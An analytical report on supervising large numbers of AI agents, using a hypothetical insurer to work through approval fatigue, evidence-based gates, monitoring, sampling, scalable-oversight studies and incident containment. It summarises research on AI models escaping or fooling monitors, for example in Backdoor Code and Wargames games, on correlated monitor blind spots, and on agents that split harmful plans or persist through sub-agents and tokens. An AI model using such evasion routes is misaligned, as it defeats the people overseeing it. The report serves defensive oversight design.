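Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse when they are paying attention.

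Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In its February study, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving actions to watching the agent, but says they may simply be attempting harder tasks. It also says that software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the software before release.

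To measure how well people judge permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for making that check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the insurer's staff would. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands.

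Yan's participants, who had no software background, did better. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused those seven 60% of the time. Most of them stopped the assistant from reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, but 88% let it phone the airport. No real money was at stake. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, or 142 seconds in total. At that speed, about 34 reviewers could click through the insurer's 100,000 actions, and the company could truthfully report that a person had approved every one.

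Mistakes are harder to catch when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a fault. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The insurer's reviewer could be misled in the same way if her screen shows a valid token, a matching claim number and a row of green ticks.

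Supervising an agent can also help people avoid manipulative website designs, such as hidden terms and default options that benefit the seller. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they were supervising an agent.

The insurer's reviewers would stop 11 of the 80 harmful actions that reach them if they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, and 48 if they did as well as Yan's participants. Neither group consisted of trained claims staff, so the insurer can't know how many its own reviewers would stop without testing them.

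### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two reasons why having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. People with automation bias accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in after many requests, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue could explain that drop, but not why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Automation bias may be part of the reason, and some testers may not have recognised the danger or cared about it.

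The insurer's reviewer would reach her fiftieth case after an hour and 40 minutes. Requiring approval for only 1% of actions would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but each would still have about as much work. Six people sharing 1,000 cases a day would have about 167 each. To limit each person to 50 a day, the insurer would need 20 reviewers and other work for them to do between reviews.

Some people tire of approval requests and turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a short command that appears to install a program may run any code hidden inside it. A reviewer who sees only "Pay claim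 518" also can't tell what the action would do.

A thief could deliberately tire the reviewer by sending dozens of harmless claims before a fraudulent one. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this kind of attack on a gate that sent most routine actions to a person. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time. Turan assumed a rate at which reviewers tire rather than measuring it, so the 40% figure is only illustrative.

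Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators get less practice at handling a system's failures as the system does more by itself. A claims manager who hasn't assessed a damaged roof for two years may not notice that an invoice is too high. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and giving them work that preserves their expertise.

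These problems are older than today's agents. In 2022, Ben Green criticised policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Mitchell and colleagues cite him in arguing that such rules list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, which covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Adding a person to a good automated check therefore won't necessarily improve it, but the result isn't an argument for removing people, because the combination could still do better than the person alone.

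### Would fewer, better-informed approvals work?

A common reply is that people would judge requests well if they received fewer of them and more information about each. Turan's simulation supports the case for fewer requests. It modelled a reviewer who is reliable for 25 cases and then tires. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Under the best setting, the reviewer saw 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. But this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan says it needs testing on people.

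Yan's experiment did test people, and those who received fewer requests did not refuse more of the excessive actions. A model first allowed eight actions that were within the user's instructions, so a second group of 44 participants received ten requests instead of 18. Those ten included all seven excessive actions. The group refused 54% of the seven, slightly less than the group that had to review every action. However, 18 requests in a day may be too few to cause fatigue, so the experiment doesn't settle what would happen to a reviewer with 167.

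A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, yet its members felt as much in control as the other participants. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a time when the person may be busy. The insurer should decide as much as it can beforehand, for example by refusing all payments to accounts less than a day old.

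More information has not reliably made people more accurate either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A study of 12 people can easily miss a modest improvement, but these findings are still a reason to have the insurer's reviewer look at the invoice before she sees the agent's explanation.

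The evidence is better for choosing reviewers who know the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair. At ten minutes a case, the insurer would need 26 reviewers instead of six.

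Seeing a failure may sharpen people's attention, but not for long. Participants caught half of the hidden faults (12 of 24) that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they caught only one of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning at the start of the month won't keep a reviewer alert until the end.

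The insurer has good reasons to ask for fewer approvals, since it can't staff more of them and tired reviewers do worse. But it shouldn't assume that the remaining approvals will be reliable. Anthropic argues that the law should not require people to approve every action. The company sells agents and would benefit if there were no such rule, but the 513 reviewers the insurer would need are a fair argument for Anthropic's position.

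### Requiring evidence instead of trust

Most products offer little between constant requests for approval and an automated check that users can't fully control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found few that combined low effort for the user, precise rules and enforcement that gives the same answer every time.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a different kind of gate, modelled on how society controls doctors and financial officers. Before dispensing a controlled drug, a pharmacist needs a valid prescription from a licensed doctor, but doesn't examine the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, an agent could plan freely, but it couldn't carry out a high-risk action until independent sources had confirmed the relevant facts.

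For the roof claim, this would work as follows:

1. The claims agent declares that it wants to pay $8,400 to account 742. A control system gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks the policy database whether the policy covers the roof, and the bank whether the account belongs to the policyholder. Each source signs its answer with its own key and includes the request number and an expiry time.
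3. The control system checks the signatures, numbers and times, and applies a fixed rule to the answers.
4. If every condition holds, the control system makes the payment or gives the agent a token for that payment only. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals later changes.

Account 742 belongs to someone else, so the bank would report a mismatch and the payment would stop without anyone having to judge whether the agent's explanation is honest. The agent can't forge the bank's answer because it doesn't have the bank's key, and it can't reuse an answer from another claim because the request number would be wrong.

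This kind of gate could cover all 5,000 daily claim payments. If 2% failed the check, one reviewer would have 100 cases a day and almost four minutes for each. She would start with a specific problem, such as a name that doesn't match, instead of a request that looks like the previous 50. Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept, so it is unknown how well the gate would perform in a working company. The gate would also depend on the bank offering such a check, and waiting for several sources would slow each payment.

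Genuine evidence can still be insufficient. The forged invoice for $11,900 would get through if the payment went to the policyholder's real account, because the bank and the policy database would both return correct information. To catch the forgery, the rule would have to require a price from an independent assessor. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that a source may be wrong or compromised, and that facts may change before the evidence expires.

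Because the control system leaves the agent's reasoning alone, an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules, and the system would allow every one. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends adding human review for new or unusual patterns. Human approval can also be part of the evidence a rule requires. In his example of an agent releasing software, the rule requires two human approvals, passing tests and a security scan with no serious findings. If a tired reviewer approves bad code, the other checks could still stop it.

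The insurer still has to decide which actions need evidence, because the control system doesn't check any others. Suppose it covers payments and bank details but lets agents change a policyholder's email address without evidence. A thief could have an agent change the address first, and the policyholder would never receive the warning about a new bank account.

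## Supervising thousands of agents and testing whether the oversight is adequate

The approval gate lets 99,000 of the insurer's daily actions go ahead without review, including 20 harmful ones. To catch those, a company can use oversight by exception. An automated monitor, often an AI model, examines every action and flags the suspicious ones. People review the flagged actions and a random sample of the rest, and use what they find to change what the agents may do.

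AI developers are already moving toward supervising agents in large numbers. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a last stage of AI adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception", and he puts Anthropic one stage short of it (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

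### What a monitor catches

Suppose the insurer's six reviewers stop working at the approval gate and instead review the actions a monitor flags. Assume the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The insurer would have to replace both assumed rates with its own measurements.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a day | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
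| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in 100, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 1,000 to one, so 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms.

Six reviewers can read 1,170 cases a day, enough to cover all the flags. If they recognise 70% of the harmful actions the monitor flags, they catch 63 of the 100, because the monitor misses ten and the reviewers miss 27. That 70% may be too high. Reviewers would catch 54 if they did only as well as Yan's volunteers, and 12 if they did as badly as Anthropic's testers. Each reviewer would also read about 180 flags a day, which is enough for approval fatigue to set in.

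A more sensitive monitor could reduce the number of harmful actions the insurer catches. Suppose the insurer adjusts the monitor to flag 95% of harmful actions, and it also wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would produce 3,092 flags a day, which would take 16 reviewers to read. If the six reviewers read as many as they can in random order, they see 36 of the 95 harmful actions flagged and recognise 25, fewer than half as many as before the adjustment. Reading the most suspicious flags first would help, if the monitor ranks them well.

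The monitor has to hold each flagged payment until a person has read it, because catching a harmful payment prevents the loss only if the money hasn't left. False alarms will delay some honest policyholders' payments. The insurer may be able to send a flagged letter immediately and correct it later if it is misleading.

### Turning findings into narrower permissions

Suppose reviewers notice that 30 of the 100 daily harmful actions are payments to account numbers that agents copied from invoices. The agents' owner then withdraws permission to pay any account that isn't in the policyholder's record. The monitor and reviewers catch 44 of the remaining 70 harmful actions, so 26 get through each day instead of 37. If the insurer had instead trained its reviewers to recognise 80% of real flags, 28 would still get through, and the reviewers would have to maintain that level every day.

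*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes automating part of this step. The system records every decision the responsible person makes on cases the rules don't settle, and a machine learning component trains on those decisions. The component can refuse an action, narrow it or demand further approval as quickly as the agent works, but it can't approve anything. If the person keeps approving the same kind of action, the component can propose a rule change for her to approve once.

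This asymmetry makes sense for the insurer, because a wrong refusal usually delays a payment, while a wrong approval may lose the money. But the history includes the reviewers' mistakes. If a tired reviewer approves almost everything for a month, the component will treat those approvals as correct and propose looser rules. The insurer should therefore check each proposed rule against cases whose correct answer it already knows.

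Someone also has to look at more than one case at a time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people examine patterns over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer, in which people enforce legal and contractual duties. If the insurer's average payment rose by 1% a week, a reviewer would see nothing odd in any one claim, but after six months the insurer would be paying about 30% more. An analyst with a chart of weekly averages could spot the rise within a couple of months.

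### How many random checks are enough

Reviewers can't learn what the monitor misses by reading its flags. They have to check actions that it didn't flag. The formula for an auditor's behavioural test applies here too, with p as the fraction of actions that have some fault and n as the number of random checks. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the insurer needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so:

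n ≈ 3/p

Ten of the 98,911 actions that the monitor doesn't flag are harmful, so p is about 0.01%. The insurer needs about 30,000 random checks to be reasonably sure of finding at least one. That is 26 days' work for six reviewers who do nothing else. If they read all the flags first, they have time for only 81 random checks a day and need 370 working days. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. If they recognise 70%, they need about 43,000 checks.

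By the same rule, after n checks without a fault, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the fault's frequency is below 3/n. If six reviewers spend a whole day on random checks and find nothing, the true rate could still be 0.26%, or about 256 harmful actions a day.

Sampling where harm is most likely is much faster. If all ten missed actions are among the 5,000 daily claim payments, p is 0.2%, and 1,500 checks are enough, which six reviewers could do in less than two days. But checking only payments would miss a fault in the insurer's letters to customers, so the insurer should keep some checks for actions of every kind.

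### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

The monitor has to read 100,000 actions a day, so the insurer may choose a cheaper, less capable model than the one its agents use. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise stronger ones. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm people long before the work becomes too difficult for them to judge, which is the usual concern. The insurer's problem is volume, because any claims manager can understand a single roof payment.

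Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping its oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks one without seeing the source text.
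- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program that must still pass its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model decides what happens.

Every model played both roles against the others. Engels and colleagues then gave each model one score as a Guard (E_G) and another as a Houdini (E_H), on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is:

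p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player who is 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues plotted these scores against each model's general ability, for which they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseer's general rating is 400 points lower:

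| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. But judges improved with general ability, while debaters became no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors. The stronger attackers were more likely to write faulty code that worked, but they were no better at hiding the faults.

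These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when the game favours the overseer, but that a single step is best when it favours the attacker.

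The experiments differ greatly from an insurer's payment system. Researchers told the models to play the attackers, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and the players included GPT-4o, which companies have since replaced with far more capable models. The percentages may not apply to the insurer, but the advice Engels and colleagues draw from them probably does. They recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from being capable than the attacker does. The insurer can do this by having its monitor compare an account number with the policyholder's record.

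*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models another arrangement, in which a judge hears two more capable consultants. It assumes that when the consultants end up agreeing, the judge almost always accepts their answer. The judge would then also accept an error that both consultants share.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method for supervising agents while they work, with formal guarantees. It uses conformal techniques, which set limits on a system's errors by testing it on cases with known answers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains a simple version, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some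 tasks, people made better decisions when they had to choose from the set. At the insurer, the claims agent would pay when only one account fits the claim and ask a reviewer when more than one does. The guarantee holds only while new claims resemble the insurer's test cases, and thieves will try to submit claims that differ from them.

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody had documented a leading AI developer using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production. The insurer can use ideas from this research, but it can't buy a proven system.

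### Monitors that make the same mistakes as the agents

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the agent's mistakes. If the agent accepts a misleading invoice, the monitor may accept it too. This arrangement is already common in AI research. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first has written.

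Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better, and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions. But all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

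Hossain and colleagues summarise this with an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, then:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three frontier models had a correlation (ρ) of 0.56, so together they supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller models had a correlation of 0.21 and supplied about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

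The insurer can use the same correlation to estimate what a second monitor would add. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1%, or one harmful action a day. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both miss is 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%. The second monitor would catch about four, rather than nine, of the ten harmful actions the first one misses each day, and it would add false alarms of its own. Judging pairs of answers is a different task from monitoring payments, so the insurer would have to measure the correlation for its own monitors.

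Researchers disagree about how much having the same developer makes models' errors more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, whereas Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier models from different companies as between three Google models. The finding that capable models tend to make similar errors is stronger, because both studies support it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as the models improved. Using a different type of AI judge may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models' errors were still correlated with those of language models.

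Mixing strong and weak models seems more promising, because in Hossain and colleagues' tests the correlation between frontier models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a mixed group of 11 judges did slightly worse by majority vote than the three frontier models alone. The insurer would probably do better to pair its monitor with a check that uses no AI, such as a fixed rule that compares the name on the account with the name on the policy. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small set of trusted examples, which the insurer could use to find out what its monitors all miss.

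### What adequate oversight requires

A company can have monitors, reviewers and samples and still oversee its agents badly. Johannes Walter, a researcher interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people stop worrying about an AI system once they hear that a human looks over it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that a poor arrangement can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

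Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as the circumstances call for it, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
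- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they may not cover the insurer's claims agents, because an agent isn't automatically a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems that companies buy because they work largely without people.

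Sterz and colleagues propose a more general standard. A person oversees a system effectively if she meets four conditions, which compare with the Act as follows:

| Condition | Closest duty in the AI Act | How the insurer's reviewer could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Override the output or stop the system | The money leaves before she can refuse |
| Access to relevant knowledge | Understand the system and interpret its output | Her screen doesn't show that another agent changed the bank details |
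| Self-control | Remain aware of over-reliance | She is on her 180th flag and no longer concentrating |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | Her bonus depends on how many cases she closes |

Sterz and colleagues call Article 14's list a loose collection. It puts a very specific item, a stop button, next to a vague duty to understand the system's limits. It mentions over-reliance but not exhaustion or boredom. It also covers the system's output but not its input, so a developer could satisfy the list without showing the reviewer the forged invoice. Sterz and colleagues admit that the four conditions are vague too, since they don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough.

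In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over autonomous systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

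Their account applies to the whole arrangement of people and agents rather than to the person at the screen. If the claims agents send money wherever an invoice directs, they don't track the insurer's reason for paying, which is to compensate the policyholder. Giving a reviewer a button to press wouldn't change that. However, agents that pay only verified accounts could be under meaningful control even when nobody is watching, provided that someone at the insurer understands and answers for them. This account suits a company with 100,000 actions a day better than Article 14 does, but it is harder to check, because finding a stop button is easier than establishing what reasons an agent responds to.

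### Four tests that the insurer could fail

None of these standards comes with a pass mark, so the insurer has to set its own before it sees the results. Here is one possible set:

| Test | Measurement | The insurer fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of risky actions that the monitor or a person examined | Any payment or change of bank details went unexamined |
| Planted errors | Share of deliberately harmful test cases that staff stopped | They stopped fewer than 60% |
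| Time | Slowest 5% of interventions, against the time until the harm is irreversible | The harm comes first |
| Authority | What happens when a reviewer refuses | The action goes ahead anyway, or refusing costs her money |

To check coverage, the insurer should look for a monitoring result for each payment on the bank's list, which includes any that bypassed the monitor. The list of risky actions should also include changes to customers' email addresses.

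The test with planted errors is the most informative. Someone outside the claims department adds 50 harmful cases to the live queue each month, and the system blocks any that staff approve. The insurer can measure separately how many the monitor flags and how many of those the reviewers refuse. If staff stop 32 of the 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%, but after eight months at the same rate the range would narrow to roughly 59–69%. The planted cases can also serve as training. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who have met a system's errors in training are better at spotting them later.

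People can plant only the errors they think of. Bodkin and colleagues describe a stronger test, called oversight red-teaming, that Chan and co-authors proposed in 2026. A company directs an AI system to try to undermine its work, then checks whether the oversight it uses in production catches the attempt. Chan and co-authors also propose recording how serious each real fault was and how long it took to discover. These records include faults that nobody anticipated, but they are available only after the damage has been done.

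The time test depends on the slowest cases, because a fault often produces many flags at once. If a faulty update generates 300 flags in a minute, six reviewers need an hour and 40 minutes to read them all, even if they do nothing else. The insurer therefore fails the test for instant payments unless the monitor holds them, but it may pass for changed bank details.

Authority is the hardest of the four to measure. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a decision that the organisation ignores by default. The insurer can test for these by asking a reviewer to refuse a real payment without warning her manager, and then checking the bank's records. It should also look at how often managers reverse refusals, and whether reviewers who refuse more often get worse appraisals. Sterz and colleagues expect some staff to approve cases they doubt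 if only refusals require a report. Asking for a one-sentence explanation for every decision would remove that incentive.

In a drone-supervision experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with a crash. A reviewer whose refusals change nothing may well stop looking for reasons to refuse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes overseers more likely to have good intentions, although it can't prevent bad ones.

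### Is oversight by sample only nominal?

Rohde gives the example of a chief executive who sets a strategy that an AI system carries out through thousands of small decisions. If nobody reviews those decisions, he argues, the executive's authority becomes "nominal in practice". He reasons that institutions can't keep up with agents, and he cites early work in cybernetics, the study of control systems, which showed that control gets worse as the controller responds more slowly. On this view, having her staff read 1,170 of 100,000 daily actions isn't enough for the insurer's head of claims to govern them.

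One reply is that managers and regulators have always supervised by checking a sample of the work. A head of claims with 400 human clerks never read most of their letters, and a bank examiner looks at only some of the loan files. Few people would say this made their authority nominal. They set rules, checked some of the work, and changed the rules or dismissed someone when they found a problem.

Sampling works better for agents than for clerks in one respect. Clerks make different mistakes, while the insurer's agents run on the same model and tend to repeat the same one. If they all make a mistake in 1% of their actions, 300 random checks will probably reveal it, and one change of permissions can stop it in all of them. But six reviewers need about two hours for those checks, and in that time the agents repeat the mistake about 250 times. A clerk with the same error rate would have made only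 a few mistakes by then.

Sampling also changes how people behave when they know their work may be checked. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation. An agent has no job to lose, so the insurer can't count on the same effect, but it can still hold the agents' owners and reviewers accountable. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this for AI research through "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the work stops until they can.

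The insurer could apply this idea by choosing one claim a week and asking the agents' owner to explain why the agents paid it and what would have stopped them. If she can't, she has authority over the agents in name only. Such an audit is still only a proposal, and it would measure what the owner understands, not how many thefts she prevents.

Government supervisors are further behind. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional monitoring isn't enough for regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. US bank supervisors have some of the most developed rules for managing model risk, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

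Rohde's objection therefore applies to only some uses of sampling. If an agent sometimes sends a policyholder the wrong form, the insurer can find the pattern in a sample, correct the letters and change the rule, so its control is as real as it was over clerks. If an agent drains an account once in 10,000 actions, reviewers would probably need weeks to see a single case, and by then the money from the other drained accounts would be gone. For such actions, the insurer has to require evidence before the payment leaves or leave the decision to a person.

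## Stopping an agent and handling an incident

Suppose the insurer updates the software of all 400 agents at nine on a Monday morning, and the update contains a fault. From then on, the agents match each claim with the previous claimant's record, so they pay the wrong people and email medical reports to strangers. Together they take 12,500 actions an hour, including 625 claim payments. If the average payment is $2,000 (another invented figure), the cost of delay looks like this:

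| Agents stopped after | Actions | Claim payments | Money sent to the wrong people | Time for six reviewers to check every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 208 | 10 | About $20,000 | About an hour |
| 15 minutes | 3,125 | 156 | About $312,000 | 3 working days |
| 1 hour | 12,500 | 625 | $1.25 million | 11 working days |
| 4 hours | 50,000 | 2,500 | $5 million | 43 working days |

The insurer has to notice the fault, confirm it, revoke the agents' credentials, and halt running and queued tasks. It then has to contain the effects on outsiders, reverse what it can, notify those affected, and decide when to resume. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) published voluntary advice on many of these steps in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. They wrote it mainly for AI developers,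 but an insurer can use much of it.

### Noticing a fault and deciding whether to pause

The insurer's monitor might produce 300 flags in the first few minutes. Six reviewers would need an hour and 40 minutes to read them, and the agents would take more than 20,000 further actions in that time. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The insurer should therefore let software pause the agents first and have people confirm the fault afterwards.

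False alarms are a price worth paying for this. Suppose an hour's pause costs the insurer $5 for each of the 625 payments it delays, or $3,125 in total, while a real fault would lose $1.25 million in the same hour. If q is the probability that an alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile when:

q × $1,250,000 > $3,125

This holds whenever q is above 0.25%, or one alarm in 400. The monitor already produces more than 1,000 flags a day, so the trigger should be a sudden rise in flags rather than a single flag.

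Pausing every agent could itself do harm, for example if some of them book hotel rooms for families whose houses have flooded. Japan AISI warns that companies may suspend too much if they can't tell how far an incident reaches. Saul (2026) advises companies to draw up a decision tree beforehand, showing what they can isolate without stopping the business and the consequences of doing nothing. The insurer might let software pause payments and outgoing email but have a manager decide whether to pause hotel bookings.

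The faulty update might not set off any security alarm, since every agent has a valid credential and nobody has attacked the company. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that Craig Porter of the research firm Gartner expects such cases to be the usual ones, predicting that violations of companies' own policies, including misguided behaviour by AI, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. A policyholder who receives a stranger's medical report may well notice the fault before the insurer does, so she needs a way to reach someone who can pause the agents.

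### Why switching off one machine may not stop an agent

Switching off the machine on which a faulty agent runs may not contain it. The agent may already have started sub-agents on other machines, each with its own token, and the platform may restart a program that stops unexpectedly. Any other program that holds a copy of a token can usually keep using it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants saw the same difficulty, because an agent can reach many tools and connected services. They wanted containment based on what an agent is authorised to do, in addition to where it runs.

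The insurer should start with the authorisation server, which can stop issuing and renewing tokens for all 400 agents at once, including any copies that nobody has found yet. However, a payment system that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept existing tokens until they expire. The agents could take about 1,040 more actions if tokens last five minutes, or 12,500 if they last an hour. The payment system can prevent this by checking with the authorisation server that each token is still valid, or by rejecting every token issued before a certain time.

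Keys from outside suppliers are harder to withdraw. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users that their keys for other companies' services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. The leaks began on 17 October 2026 and affected 1.4% of users, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article about the case sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust. The article points out that only the company that issued such a key can cancel it, at the request of an account holder who may not know about the leak.

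Saul therefore recommends listing an agent's keys, accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. The BeyondTrust article proposes measuring readiness by how quickly a company can identify every credential a given agent could use. The insurer could time this in a drill. If it takes an hour, the agents will have taken 12,500 actions before anyone knows which credentials to revoke.

Next, the insurer halts the running copies and any other agents that received the same update. It should freeze them, because deleting them may destroy evidence. The three agencies advise keeping records even of actions that a system refused, since these show what an agent was trying to do.

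Stopping the agents doesn't cancel work they have already handed over. The bank may be holding payments to release at noon, and the mail system may have hundreds of emails queued. The agents may also have left tasks for one another. Unless staff freeze these queues, some faulty payments will still go out on Monday, and others may go out when the agents restart on Wednesday.

### Containing and reversing the effects

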